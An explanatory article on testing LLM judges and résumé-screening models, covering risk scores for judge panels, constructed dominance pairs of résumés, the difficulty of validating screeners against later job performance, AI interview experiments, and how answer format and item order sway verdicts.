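An applicant can't tell from a good average result whether the verdict on their own letter is right. A common precaution is to ask several LLM judges and take the majority vote. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) tested panels of 5 to 17 judges on five benchmarks and found that the majority disagreed with the benchmark's labels on 19% to 37% of items. In one comparison of two chatbot answers, every judge on the panel chose the answer that the human rater had rejected.

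Ba and colleagues propose a risk score, SCUR, that needs no human labels. It rises when the panel as a whole is close to undecided, when a judge's confidence differs from what the other judges' answers would predict, and when verdicts are sensitive to the order of the answers or the wording of the rubric. The unanimous panel got a very high risk score because its verdict was unusually sensitive to order and wording.

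The researchers then compared the error rate for all verdicts with the rate for the half that had the lowest risk scores:

| Benchmark | What the judges decide | All verdicts | Lowest-risk half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Which answer a person preferred | 34.3% | 19.5% |
| HaluEval | Whether an answer contains invented facts | 19.4% | 7.9% |
| MMLU | Which exam answer is correct | 23.0% | 6.2% |
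| LLMBar | Which answer follows the instructions | 37.1% | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² | Which answer meets the request better | 21.0% | 16.0% |

The score reduced errors on every benchmark, and the proportional drop was largest on MMLU, where the questions have correct answers. Some of the remaining "errors" on Chatbot Arena may come from labels that record a minority vote. The LLMEval² figures are less certain because each test used only 40 items.

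SCUR ranks verdicts by risk but doesn't give the probability that any one of them is wrong. Half the verdicts will always rank as lower-risk, even if the whole panel of judges is poor. If all the judges share a bias that doesn't depend on the order or the rubric, their verdicts can be confidently wrong and still get low risk scores. Ba and colleagues therefore recommend using the score to decide which verdicts a person should check first, and advise against using it to automate high-stakes decisions.

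The hospital could use it to decide which letters its managers read first. But the hospital shouldn't assume the verdicts on the rest are correct, since even the lowest-risk verdicts in these tests were wrong about one time in seven on average.

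## Whether a screener picks the better-qualified applicant

Before buying résumé-screening software, a hospital would like to test it on pairs of applicants where the hospital already knows who is better qualified. Its past hiring decisions don't reliably show this.

Another LLM could supply the answers, but then the result depends on which LLM supplies them. *AutoScreen-FW* (Xu, Yamamoto and Morishima, 2026) tested a small open model this way on résumés for Japanese graduate jobs. The small model beat GPT-5 mini under one set of answers and lost slightly under the others.

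Castleman and colleagues write the two résumés so that one applicant has everything relevant that the other has and something more, so they don't need to ask anyone which applicant is better qualified.

### The dominance rule

For a given job, let X⁺ be the set of attributes that matter, and let f(c) be everything on applicant c's résumé, from degrees to hobbies. The overlap of the two, f(c) ∩ X⁺, is the part of the résumé that should count. Castleman and colleagues require a valid screener to follow two rules:

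(f(c) ∩ X⁺) ⊃ (f(c′) ∩ X⁺) ⇒ c ≻ c′

(f(c) ∩ X⁺) = (f(c′) ∩ X⁺) ⇒ c ∼ c′

Under the dominance rule, the screener should pick an applicant who has all of a rival's relevant qualifications and at least one more. If two applicants have the same relevant qualifications, the screener should treat them as equal and abstain.

Suppose a software engineering job calls for Python, SQL (a language for querying databases) and three years' experience. Applicant A has all three and plays chess. To create applicant B, copy A's résumé, take out SQL and replace chess with hiking. The parts that count are now

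A: {Python, SQL, three years}

B: {Python, three years}

Applicant A has all of B's qualifications plus SQL, so the screener should pick A. If B's résumé also listed SQL, the screener should abstain, because a hobby is not a reason to prefer either applicant.

Deleting the word "SQL" from B's list of skills isn't enough to make B less qualified on paper. If B's résumé still describes three years of writing database reports, a sensible reader will assume B knows SQL and may rate the two applicants as equal.

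### How the researchers built the pairs

Castleman and colleagues collected 186 job descriptions, covering 25 job titles, from the recruitment platform Greenhouse. Most were for roles common at technology companies, such as software engineer or product manager. An LLM listed each job's required and preferred qualifications and wrote a basic résumé that met only the required ones. It then made weaker versions by removing one to three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding one to three preferred ones.

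For the equal pairs, the LLM reworded the basic résumé without changing the qualifications. The researchers then added names or awards that suggested different races or genders. Some models chose certain groups more often than others.

Nine models from 2024 and 2025 compared the résumés two at a time, with 6,809 pairs in total. Each model could answer "first", "second" or "ABSTAIN", with instructions to abstain if the applicants were equally qualified. The researchers checked 80 pairs by hand and removed four that had minor errors. They also removed unequal pairs whose résumés differed by fewer than 120 characters. Selection accuracy is the share of unequal pairs in which a model chose the stronger applicant. Removing these pairs changed it by no more than 0.03 for any model.

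### How often the models chose the stronger applicant

These are the selection accuracies for seven of the nine models. The lower end of each range is for résumés written by Claude Sonnet 4 and the upper end for those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Model | Three differences | Two differences | One difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.99 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.87–0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.93–0.98 | 0.83–0.90 |
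| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.98 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.82–0.88 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.91–0.95 | 0.84–0.93 | 0.66–0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73–0.81 | 0.74–0.77 | 0.64–0.67 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.86–0.97 | 0.74–0.90 | 0.50–0.59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76–0.88 | 0.66–0.77 | 0.44–0.50 |

The best models rarely failed to pick the better-qualified applicant when the two applicants differed in three qualifications. When the applicants differed in only one, even Claude Sonnet 4 failed in roughly one pair in ten. Castleman and colleagues suspect that such small differences are common among applicants for competitive jobs.

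When there is one difference, GPT-4o mini scores barely above the 0.50 expected from a coin toss, but 93% of its errors were refusals to choose, which a coin toss can't produce. The median across the nine models was also 93%.

The kind of error can matter more than the overall score. Averaging each model's six figures equally and applying its mix of errors gives these rough shares:

| Model | Chose the stronger | Abstained | Chose the weaker |
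|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 10% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 31% | 2% |

Llama 3.1 8B has higher selection accuracy than Llama 3.3 70B, but it chose the weaker applicant about nine times as often. An employer whose staff review the undecided cases would be better off with Llama 3.3 70B, though they would have to review nearly a third of all cases.

Castleman and colleagues argue that models making high-stakes decisions should lean towards abstaining, since a person can then take over. This works only if someone reviews the undecided applicants. If the software leaves them off the shortlist, it has in effect rejected them.

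### Abstaining between equals

A screener that always abstained would be right about every equal pair and wrong about every unequal one. An evaluator therefore needs both results. The researchers report them for software engineers and, using job advertisements from LinkedIn and Indeed, for nurse practitioners:

| Model | Engineers: chose the stronger | Engineers: abstained between equals | Nurses: chose the stronger | Nurses: abstained between equals |
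|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.23 |

Gemma 3 12B did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 at picking the better-qualified engineer from a pair. But it also picked a winner in 63% of the pairs where the two were equally qualified, so an employer would learn much less from its choice.

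The wording of the prompt can change how readily a model abstains. Rephrasing the prompt by hand, without changing its meaning, raised Gemma's abstention rate between equally qualified applicants from 0.37 to 0.89 and lowered its selection accuracy from 0.96 to 0.69. Gemma abstained more often whether or not one applicant was better qualified. Claude Sonnet 4's selection accuracy fell only from 0.97 to 0.95.

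Newer models seem to reliably rate applicants as equal when their applications are nearly identical. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the same application under four different names. The models ranked the four as equal every time, and did the same when only a detail such as a hobby differed. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, compared résumés with and without a section on interests and community activities. When models could declare a tie, seven of nine open-weight models did so in at least 94% of pairs.

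These tests were easier than Castleman and colleagues' because most or all of the text was the same. A model comparing reworded résumés has to recognise the same qualification when it is described in different words.

### When the "right" answer is debatable

The dominance rule gives the right answer only if the LLM's edits leave the stronger résumé with every qualification in the basic one. One of Castleman and colleagues' examples doesn't meet this condition. The basic résumé belongs to a product manager with a business degree who has managed suppliers' budgets and service agreements. The "stronger" version adds a computer science degree and experience with AI translation tools, but drops the business degree and the line about budgets. An employer who cares about budgets could reasonably prefer the original.

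The LLM's instructions may have encouraged this. It had to add qualifications while keeping the résumé about the same length, with a similar number of bullet points, so new material could easily replace existing material.

In another pair, one applicant has a computer science degree from Harvard and the other lists no education. Seven of eight models abstained, which counted as an error. But the job asked for a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience", so a screener that gave the second applicant credit for experience could fairly call the two equal.

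People don't always agree with constructed answers either. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, built résumés by the same method and showed pairs to experts in the relevant fields, with the edits highlighted. The experts agreed with the intended order in 79.6% of 186 judgments. Some of the models' "errors" on pairs with a single difference may therefore be defensible, and it isn't reasonable to require a perfect score on these pairs.

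### Real résumés and soft skills

Castleman and colleagues also used a small set of anonymised résumés that people had posted on Reddit. They added any required qualifications that were missing, then created stronger and weaker versions as before. For software engineers, selection accuracy was 0.09 lower on average than with the fully artificial résumés, mostly because the models abstained more. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.92 and Llama 3.3 70B's from 0.72 to 0.43. An LLM had edited and reworded these résumés, so the models might do worse on unedited ones.

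The models were also slightly less accurate when the applicants differed in a soft skill, such as passion or curiosity, than when they differed in an educational credential (0.81 against 0.85). This seems to fit the idea that vague qualities are harder to judge, but the position of the skill on the page may explain the gap. Accuracy was only 0.66 for the 28 qualifications that appeared nowhere except in the résumé's opening summary, and 27 of those were soft skills. If all 27 were among the 92 soft skills in the comparison, the average for the other 65 was

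(0.81 × 92 − 0.66 × 27) / 65 ≈ 0.87

which is slightly higher than the figure for educational credentials.

A model may also be right to ignore a claim in a summary. In one pair, the "stronger" applicant's summary mentioned "technical curiosity and passion" for new technology, and six of nine models abstained. The hospital might likewise want its screener to ignore "strong communicator" in a nurse's summary if the nurse gives no example.

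### Newer tests

Castleman and colleagues first posted their study in February 2026, and the models they tested are now at least a year old. The larger and newer models generally did better, so today's strongest models would probably score higher, especially when the applicants differ in only one way. But later tests of whether models can pick the stronger applicant have mostly used smaller or open-weight models.

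Roy and colleagues tested four open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, and found that the models' choice between two résumés depended heavily on which came first.

*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, September 2026) avoided that problem by having models score each résumé separately. Chen and Xiao created 102 applicants for 17 occupations, with two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified for each. A model was right about a pair if it gave the stronger applicant the higher score. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest accuracy, 0.781, compared with 0.488 for a standard keyword-matching formula.

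The researchers then presented the same facts differently, for example in paragraphs instead of bullet points or in more polished prose. This changed the result of 29.6% of Llama's comparisons, although some of those changes were only into or out of a tie. All the LLMs in this study were small models from 2024, so the results show the risk of using cheap models as screeners more than they show how well current models perform.

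### Most choices involve a trade-off

If one engineer knows SQL and another knows Docker, a tool for packaging software, neither dominates the other, so the dominance rule doesn't determine which is better qualified. This happens more often as the number of relevant qualifications grows.

As a rough illustration, suppose ten qualifications matter and each applicant has a 50% chance of having each one. A has everything B has unless B has some qualification that A lacks, and the chance of that is 1/4 for each qualification. After excluding the cases where the two are identical, the chance that either applicant dominates the other is

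2 × [(3/4)¹⁰ − (1/2)¹⁰] ≈ 0.11

With five qualifications, one applicant would dominate the other 41% of the time, and with twenty, only 0.6%. Real qualifications tend to go together, which makes dominance more common. But applicants also differ in how much experience they have and how good their work was, which makes dominance less common because each has more ways to be better than the other.

A screener can also pass the dominance test with priorities that the employer would reject. If it gives every relevant qualification a positive weight and adds them up, an extra qualification always raises the total, so the dominating applicant wins whatever the weights are. The hospital's two judges who disagreed about experience and writing could both get a perfect score on this test and still recommend different ward managers. A screener with weights like those that Hoffmann and colleagues found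 in Gemini 2.0 Flash, where too little experience counted against a developer more than the wrong skills did, could also get a perfect score.

Castleman and colleagues describe success on their test as necessary but not sufficient for real-world validity. They also suggest that a screener that is valid on pairs can rank a whole pool of applicants, because its preferences won't form a cycle. But success on dominance pairs alone doesn't rule out cycles. Among three applicants with different strengths, a screener could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A without breaking the dominance rule.

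An employer can still use the method to rule out bad screeners, since it works with the employer's own job advertisements. The hospital could then add pairs in which each applicant has a different strength, once its managers have agreed which applicant in each pair is better qualified.

Trade-offs are probably one reason screeners do less well on real shortlists. RecruitBench, a Stanford student project by Sood, contains 1,594 pairings of a résumé with a job at a startup. Professional recruiters had already screened the candidates, so there were fewer easy rejections. The best method predicted who would advance in the interview process with an AUC of 0.685, which means that given a random candidate who advanced and a random one who didn't, it ranked the first higher 68.5% of the time. The other 31.5% weren't necessarily mistakes, because the employers may sometimes have advanced the wrong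 person.

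## Job performance as a test of hiring judgments

A hospital hires nurses to do a job well, so the natural test of an LLM judge is whether the people it recommends turn out to be good nurses. The hospital seems to have the data for this test: old applications, a list of the people it hired, and supervisors' later ratings of them. An LLM judge could score the old applications, and the hospital could compare the scores with the ratings.

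### The missing records of rejected applicants

Suppose the hospital once hired 20 of 100 applicants. An LLM judge now reads all 100 applications and picks its own 20. The hospital had hired eight of the judge's picks, and seven of those eight became good nurses.

The 88% figure covers only the eight of the judge's 20 picks that the hospital hired. The hospital rejected the other 12 and doesn't know how they would have done. The judge's share of good picks could therefore be anywhere from 35% (7 of 20), if all 12 would have been poor nurses, to 95% (19 of 20), if all 12 would have been good. The eight nurses also aren't a fair sample of the judge's picks, because the hospital's managers chose them too, perhaps after an interview that wasn't part of the judge's input.

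Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. More records of the same kind don't solve it. If the hospital has never hired anyone with a long gap in their work history, 10,000 old applications won't show whether such people make good nurses.

The hospital could solve part of the problem by drawing lots among its borderline applicants, hiring the winners and seeing how they do. It could also assign applicants at random to two selection procedures and compare the people hired through each.

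### How a good judge can look like a poor one

Predictive validity is the correlation between a selection score and later job performance. A hospital that calculates this correlation using only the people it hired will usually underestimate it.

One reason is range restriction. If the hospital hires only applicants who score above 90 on a drug-calculation test, all its nurses have similar scores, and the small differences between them won't explain much about who does the job well. The test may have been very useful for keeping out applicants who scored 40, but they aren't in the data.

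If the hospital hires purely on the score, the correlation among those hired is

r(hired) = u × r / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

Here r is the correlation among all applicants, and u is the spread of scores among those hired divided by the spread among all applicants. If scores follow a bell curve and an employer hires the top fifth of applicants, u is about 0.47. When r is 0.50, the correlation among those hired is then about 0.26.

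The other reason is that performance ratings are noisy. Two supervisors often rate the same nurse differently, and this random disagreement weakens any correlation with the ratings. Statisticians call the effect attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the rating)

The reliability is the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same people. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, an older meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others), found an average of 0.52. A judge with a true correlation of 0.50 would therefore show

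0.50 × √0.52 ≈ 0.36

The ratings may be somewhat more reliable than that. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) combined 132 samples and found an average reliability of 0.65, with 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other staff. At those levels, the correlation of 0.50 would appear as about 0.38 for ward managers and 0.41 for nurses.

Together, range restriction and a rating reliability of 0.52 would reduce the correlation the hospital sees to 0.26 × √0.52 ≈ 0.19. The hospital would need ratings for about 215 nurses to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that correlation from zero. Many employers never hire that many people for one job, which helps explain why they rarely run this test.

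The attenuation formula deals only with random disagreement. If an LLM judge shares a bias with the supervisors, it will appear to predict performance better than it does.

### How well other hiring methods predict performance

Researchers can use these formulas in reverse to estimate the true correlation from the observed one, but they can overcorrect. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that psychologists had been overcorrecting for decades.

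Range restriction can be severe in studies where employers test applicants and measure their performance later, but earlier reviews wrongly applied the large correction from those studies to all studies. In about 80% of studies, researchers test people who already work for the employer. The employer didn't use that test to hire them, so their scores usually vary almost as much as applicants' scores would.

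The table shows some estimates from Schmidt and Hunter's influential 1998 review and from Sackett and colleagues (2022). The last column converts the 2022 estimate into the chance that, of two random applicants, the one with the higher score is the better performer. The conversion assumes bell-shaped scores and uses the formula 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

| Method | 1998 | 2022 | Higher scorer is the better performer |
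|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions and scoring for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Biographical questionnaire, scored by what has predicted performance before | 0.35 | 0.38 | 62% |
| Work sample (doing part of the job) | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Assessment centre (a set of job simulations) | 0.37 | 0.29 | 59% |
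| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

A follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), revised two of these figures. It lowered the figure for cognitive ability to 0.23, based on 113 studies from this century. It also raised the figure for assessment centres to 0.33, because employers use these mostly for managers and new data suggested that ratings of managers' performance had a reliability of only 0.46. With the reliability of 0.57 from the 2024 meta-analysis, the same calculation gives about 0.30, so that increase may not last.

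Oh, Le and Roth dispute the lower estimates, arguing that range restriction can matter among existing employees too. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can, but only if the employer hired a tenth of applicants or fewer and selected them using something very similar to the test under study. They think few of the studies met both conditions.

Validities also vary widely around these averages. For structured interviews, the middle 80% of estimated validities runs from 0.18 to 0.66, so a well-designed interview for one job may be far more useful than a careless one for another. Sackett and colleagues estimate that combining six common methods with the best weighting would raise validity to 0.61, which by the same conversion means picking the better performer 71% of the time.

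No method in the table comes close to the scores of over 90% that the best models got on constructed résumé pairs. In those pairs, the models only had to pick out the résumé with an extra qualification, which is much easier than predicting who will do the job better.

The low figure for years of experience means that, on average, a more experienced candidate is hardly more likely to perform better. This should also worry anyone who uses an LLM to read résumés, because in Hoffmann and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.0 Flash took off more points for too little experience than for anything else they reported. A minimum amount of experience may still matter a great deal for a particular job.

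### AI interviews with human decisions

Very few studies compare LLM scores with job performance. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) review 40 representative works on AI in recruitment and warn that better predictions on a company's private records don't prove better hiring or better performance. Some field experiments follow applicants beyond the first screening, and the largest is about interviews.

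For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and could ask its own follow-up questions. Applicants then took a standardised test of language and analytical skills.

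Human recruiters reviewed each applicant's interview and test results, scored the applicant and decided whether to make an offer. The AI only collected the information they judged, though the headline of Chicago Booth's article about the experiment, *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, could suggest otherwise.

Of the applicants interviewed by the AI, 9.73% got an offer, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by a human, an increase of 12%. The AI-interviewed applicants were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. The company's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse.

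Most of the 17% comes from the extra offers, since a company that hires more people will normally have more of them left after a month. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by AI were only 6% more likely to still be there. Still, retention didn't fall when recruiters made more offers, which is encouraging because we might expect the additional hires to be weaker and to leave sooner.

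Judging by the transcripts, the AI may have done well because its interviews covered more topics on average and drew out more of the kind of conversation that led to offers in interviews by humans. However, 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical difficulties affected 7%.

Staying for a month is an imperfect measure of job performance, because a poor worker may stay and a good one may leave early for a better offer. The revised version of the study (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) also reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the experiment ended.

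The experiment is good evidence that an LLM can ask useful interview questions. It doesn't test whether an LLM can judge the answers.

### When the AI also rates the applicants

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which an LLM interviewed applicants for technical jobs and then rated each of their skills from "Not Familiar" to "Senior". Recruiters drew up the shortlists, and a hiring manager who knew nothing about the experiment interviewed everyone on them.

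In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants had completed the AI interview, and the researchers randomly decided whether recruiters would see the AI's report on each one. Of the applicants shortlisted with the report, 46% passed the final interview, compared with 29% of those shortlisted from résumés and a keyword-based score. In the second experiment, the AI interview was part of a real hiring process with 34,493 applicants, and the gap was 20 percentage points.

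Both gaps are very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from about 1 to 34 points in the first experiment and from −3 to 43 in the second. Two of the four researchers work for micro1, the company that makes the AI interviewer.

The report seems to help partly by checking what applicants claim. In the second experiment, about 21% of those who completed the interview had listed a required skill that the AI rated as "Not Familiar". An independent expert who reviewed 60 recorded interviews agreed with the AI on 96.1% of decisions about whether the applicant had shown any skill at all. Whether someone can use a given programming language is much closer to having a right answer than whether they would be a good colleague.

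But passing another interview isn't the same as performing well on the job, and Aka and colleagues say they have no data on performance or retention after hiring. If the hiring manager's judgment is poor, a report that accurately predicts that judgment won't help identify better engineers.

The researchers found one outcome they could measure even for rejected applicants, whether a person's LinkedIn profile showed a new job five months later. It did for 23% of those who passed the AI interview and 21% of those who failed it, so the AI's verdict barely predicted who would find work. But finding work also depends on how hard someone is looking, which may be why only 16% of those who skipped the interview had a new job.

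Requiring an AI interview can also add to the missing records, because many applicants drop out and the employer has no record of how well they would have done the job. In the second experiment, about 75% of those invited never completed the interview. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) studied recorded interviews that an AI assesses. According to Aka and colleagues, requiring such an interview reduced the number of applicants who continued by about 53% and mostly put off women and the most qualified applicants.

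The clearest case of an LLM making the choice itself comes from teacher recruitment. In *Recruitment Screening with Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2024) registered a trial that randomly assigned applications to human screening, human screening with AI help, or selection by the AI's score alone. They report that selection by GPT-4 alone raised "downstream hiring success" by 11 percentage points, or 73%, over human screening, which implies a rise from about 15% to 26%. Giving human screeners the AI's advice made no difference, because they mostly ignored it.

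That result is evidence against the assumption that a person should always make the final decision on who passes the first screening. But it appears to measure success in the rest of the hiring process, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 chose better teachers.

### Automated scores compared with performance

Older systems have been tested against job performance, while LLM judges mostly have not. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* reports that machine-learning scores for recorded interviews had an average correlation of 0.24 with performance across five organisations. If the performance measures had a reliability of 0.65, correcting for that noise would raise the correlation to about 0.30, roughly level with a cognitive ability test and well below a good structured interview.

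*Developing and validating automated scoring for an audio constructed response simulation* used BERT, an early language model that can classify text but can't hold a conversation. The researchers trained it to copy the scores experts gave to spoken answers from employees at a multinational technology company. Its scores correlated at 0.66 to 0.74 with the experts' scores, but only 0.08 to 0.21 with supervisors' ratings of the employees' job performance.

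Some of that drop comes from noise in the ratings, since the figures corrected for it are 0.17 to 0.25. Even so, the system would look much better to someone who saw only its agreement with experts than to someone who saw how weakly it predicted job performance.

### Agreement with recruiters

Most employers have no good performance data, so a natural alternative is to check whether an LLM judge agrees with experienced recruiters. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes earlier research in which LLM scores correlated only weakly with human judgments, and cites a 2025 study by Vaishampayan and colleagues to support checking LLM outputs carefully against human criteria. In *Signal or Noise?*, Varshney and Ganuthula (2025) compared Claude, GPT and Gemini with three recruitment experts and found that all three models' scores differed significantly from the experts'.

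These may not be failures. A model that rates applicants more generously than recruiters do may still rank them in the same order. If the order differs, the recruiters may be the ones who are wrong.

Suppose the recruiters' verdicts are about as good as an unstructured interview, with a correlation of 0.19 with performance. Judge A copies them perfectly, so it has an agreement of 1 and a predictive validity of 0.19. Judge B has a predictive validity of 0.42. If B and the recruiters have nothing in common except that both pick up some signs of good performance, the correlation between them will be only

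0.19 × 0.42 ≈ 0.08

A test of agreement with recruiters would therefore reject Judge B, even though it predicts performance more than twice as well. In practice, B would probably agree with the recruiters more than this, because both would read the same résumés and react to some of the same things. But a judge can't do better than the recruiters without sometimes disagreeing with them, and this test counts every disagreement as a mistake.

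### Matching past hires

The other common substitute is to check whether the judge picks the people an employer chose. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, using roughly 10,000 real candidate-job pairs from 2023 and 2024. They counted a candidate as successful if he or she got an on-site interview, an offer or the job.

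The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software. They compared Eightfold's own model, Match Score, with nine LLMs. Match Score had an AUC of 0.85, and the best LLMs reached 0.77.

This shows that Match Score is better at predicting whom employers will choose, as we would expect, since Eightfold had trained it on earlier hiring data, while the LLMs were given only the résumé and the job description. The comparison would favor Match Score even more if any of the recruiters had seen its scores when deciding whom to interview.

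An employer's choice also depends on more than who was best. Zhao and Wei point out that hiring records mix qualification with exposure and preference. A recruiter may have filled the post before reaching a good application, or the best candidate may have withdrawn to take another job. In both cases the record shows that the candidate wasn't hired, so a judge that recommends that person is marked down.

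Past mistakes get into the test in the same way. Anzenberg and colleagues mention an Amazon model that learned from old hiring data to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". If the model had been tested against those same hiring decisions, marking down these résumés could have made it look more accurate. Performance records might not have exposed the problem either, because Amazon had none for the women it had turned down.

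Past decisions are still useful for finding cases that need a closer look. The hospital could take the applications on which the judge and its recruiters disagreed most and have someone check the facts in each. This could show whether the judge made a mistake, such as overlooking a missing nursing licence, or the recruiters did, such as overlooking four years in intensive care.

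## How answer format, order and repetition change the verdict

A hospital can ask an LLM judge whether to shortlist a nurse, what score out of 100 to give the nurse, or which of two nurses is stronger. The nurse's résumé is the same each time, so the answers should be consistent. The first experiment in the November 2026 study by Roy and colleagues tests whether they are.

### Six ways to ask

The researchers took 14 job descriptions from India, for jobs ranging from software engineer to orthopaedic surgeon. Using Castleman and colleagues' method, they made a basic résumé for each job and 14 variants, which lacked up to three required qualifications or had up to three extra preferred ones. Four open-weight models assessed the 210 résumés in six formats:

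| Format | What the model returns |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | Shortlist or reject |
| Five-point scale | A suitability grade from 1 to 5 |
| Score | A suitability score from 0 to 100 |
| Checklist | "Present", "absent" or "unclear" for each qualification |
| Pair | The stronger of two applicants, or a tie |
| List | A ranking of four applicants |

Each model assessed each résumé 20 times. This table gives the number of jobs, out of 14, in which the average verdict got worse after the researchers removed one or three required qualifications:

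| Model | Yes or no: one | Yes or no: three | 1 to 5: one | 1 to 5: three | 0 to 100: one | 0 to 100: three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 11 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 | 14 |

A yes-or-no answer can hide large differences in how a model scores résumés. One backend software engineering job required backend experience and three skills: REST APIs (a standard way for programs to exchange data), SQL and automated testing. MiniMax-M3 gave the original résumé an average score of 72.0. The average fell to 59.5 for a version without the three skills and rose to 81.2 for a version with three preferred qualifications added. But when the researchers asked for a yes or no, the model shortlisted every version every time.

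Adding preferred qualifications to a résumé rarely changed any model's yes-or-no answer. This is reasonable, because the original résumé already met every requirement and deserved a yes. After three additions, the 0-to-100 score rose in all 14 jobs for three of the models and in nine for Nemotron.

The comparison somewhat favors the 0-to-100 scale, because it counts changes of any size and a finer scale can register smaller ones. Even if an edit made no real difference, random variation would move the average in the expected direction about half the time, so Nemotron's nine out of 14 is weak evidence that it gave credit for the additions.

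On the checklist, all four models reliably found the preferred qualifications that the researchers had added. They were much less reliable at reporting missing required ones, with detection rates from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A model can confirm a skill from a single line, but to report it absent, the model has to check the whole résumé and not infer the skill from related work. Some inferences from related work may be reasonable. A hospital could ask the judge to quote the line behind each "present" so that a person can see which ones are inferred.

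The effect of each qualification on the score also differed between models. For a hospital operations manager, removing the evidence of work on quality and safety lowered the score given by GPT-OSS-120B by an estimated 9.2 points and the score given by Nemotron by 0.3.

### A score of 70 from two different models

An employer that uses scores has to choose a cut-off. Roy and colleagues found the cut-off that best reproduced each model's own yes-or-no decisions. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron, and 73 for both DeepSeek and GPT-OSS-120B.

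If an employer set its cut-off at 73 while using DeepSeek, then switched to MiniMax-M3 to save money, it would reject the software engineer who scored 72.0 and met every requirement. If it lowered the cut-off to 53, it would accept the version that scored 59.5 and lacked three required skills.

The second mistake happens because these cut-offs reproduce each model's decisions, including the bad ones. Nemotron's scores matched its own yes-or-no answers with a balanced accuracy of 98.7%, even though those answers hardly changed when qualifications were missing. To find a useful cut-off, an employer needs applications for which it already knows the right decision.

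### First or last

Comparing applicants directly avoids having to set a cut-off, but it introduces position bias, where the order of the items changes the verdict. All four models in Roy and colleagues' experiment picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron and 45% for DeepSeek, and both picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. Some of their other verdicts may have been ties, so they didn't necessarily prefer the weaker applicant most of the time.

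The researchers also tried all 24 possible orders of four résumés. The strongest applicant was still the most likely to be chosen, but their chance was highest when their résumé came last and fell as it moved towards the top.

Other models favour the first item in a list. Vohra and Ravikiran also had their five models rank groups of four applications that differed in quality. Being listed first improved an application's rank by an average of 0.11 places, a small effect but at least as large as any effect of the applicants' names in the same rankings.

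The layout of the prompt can determine which position has the advantage. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. The two summaries in each pair were about the same length, and the judge had to pick one. Reversing their order changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout.

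In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. Judges tended to favour the first summary when the article came first and the second when it came last. An employer could therefore accidentally reverse the bias by moving the job description from the top of the prompt to the bottom.

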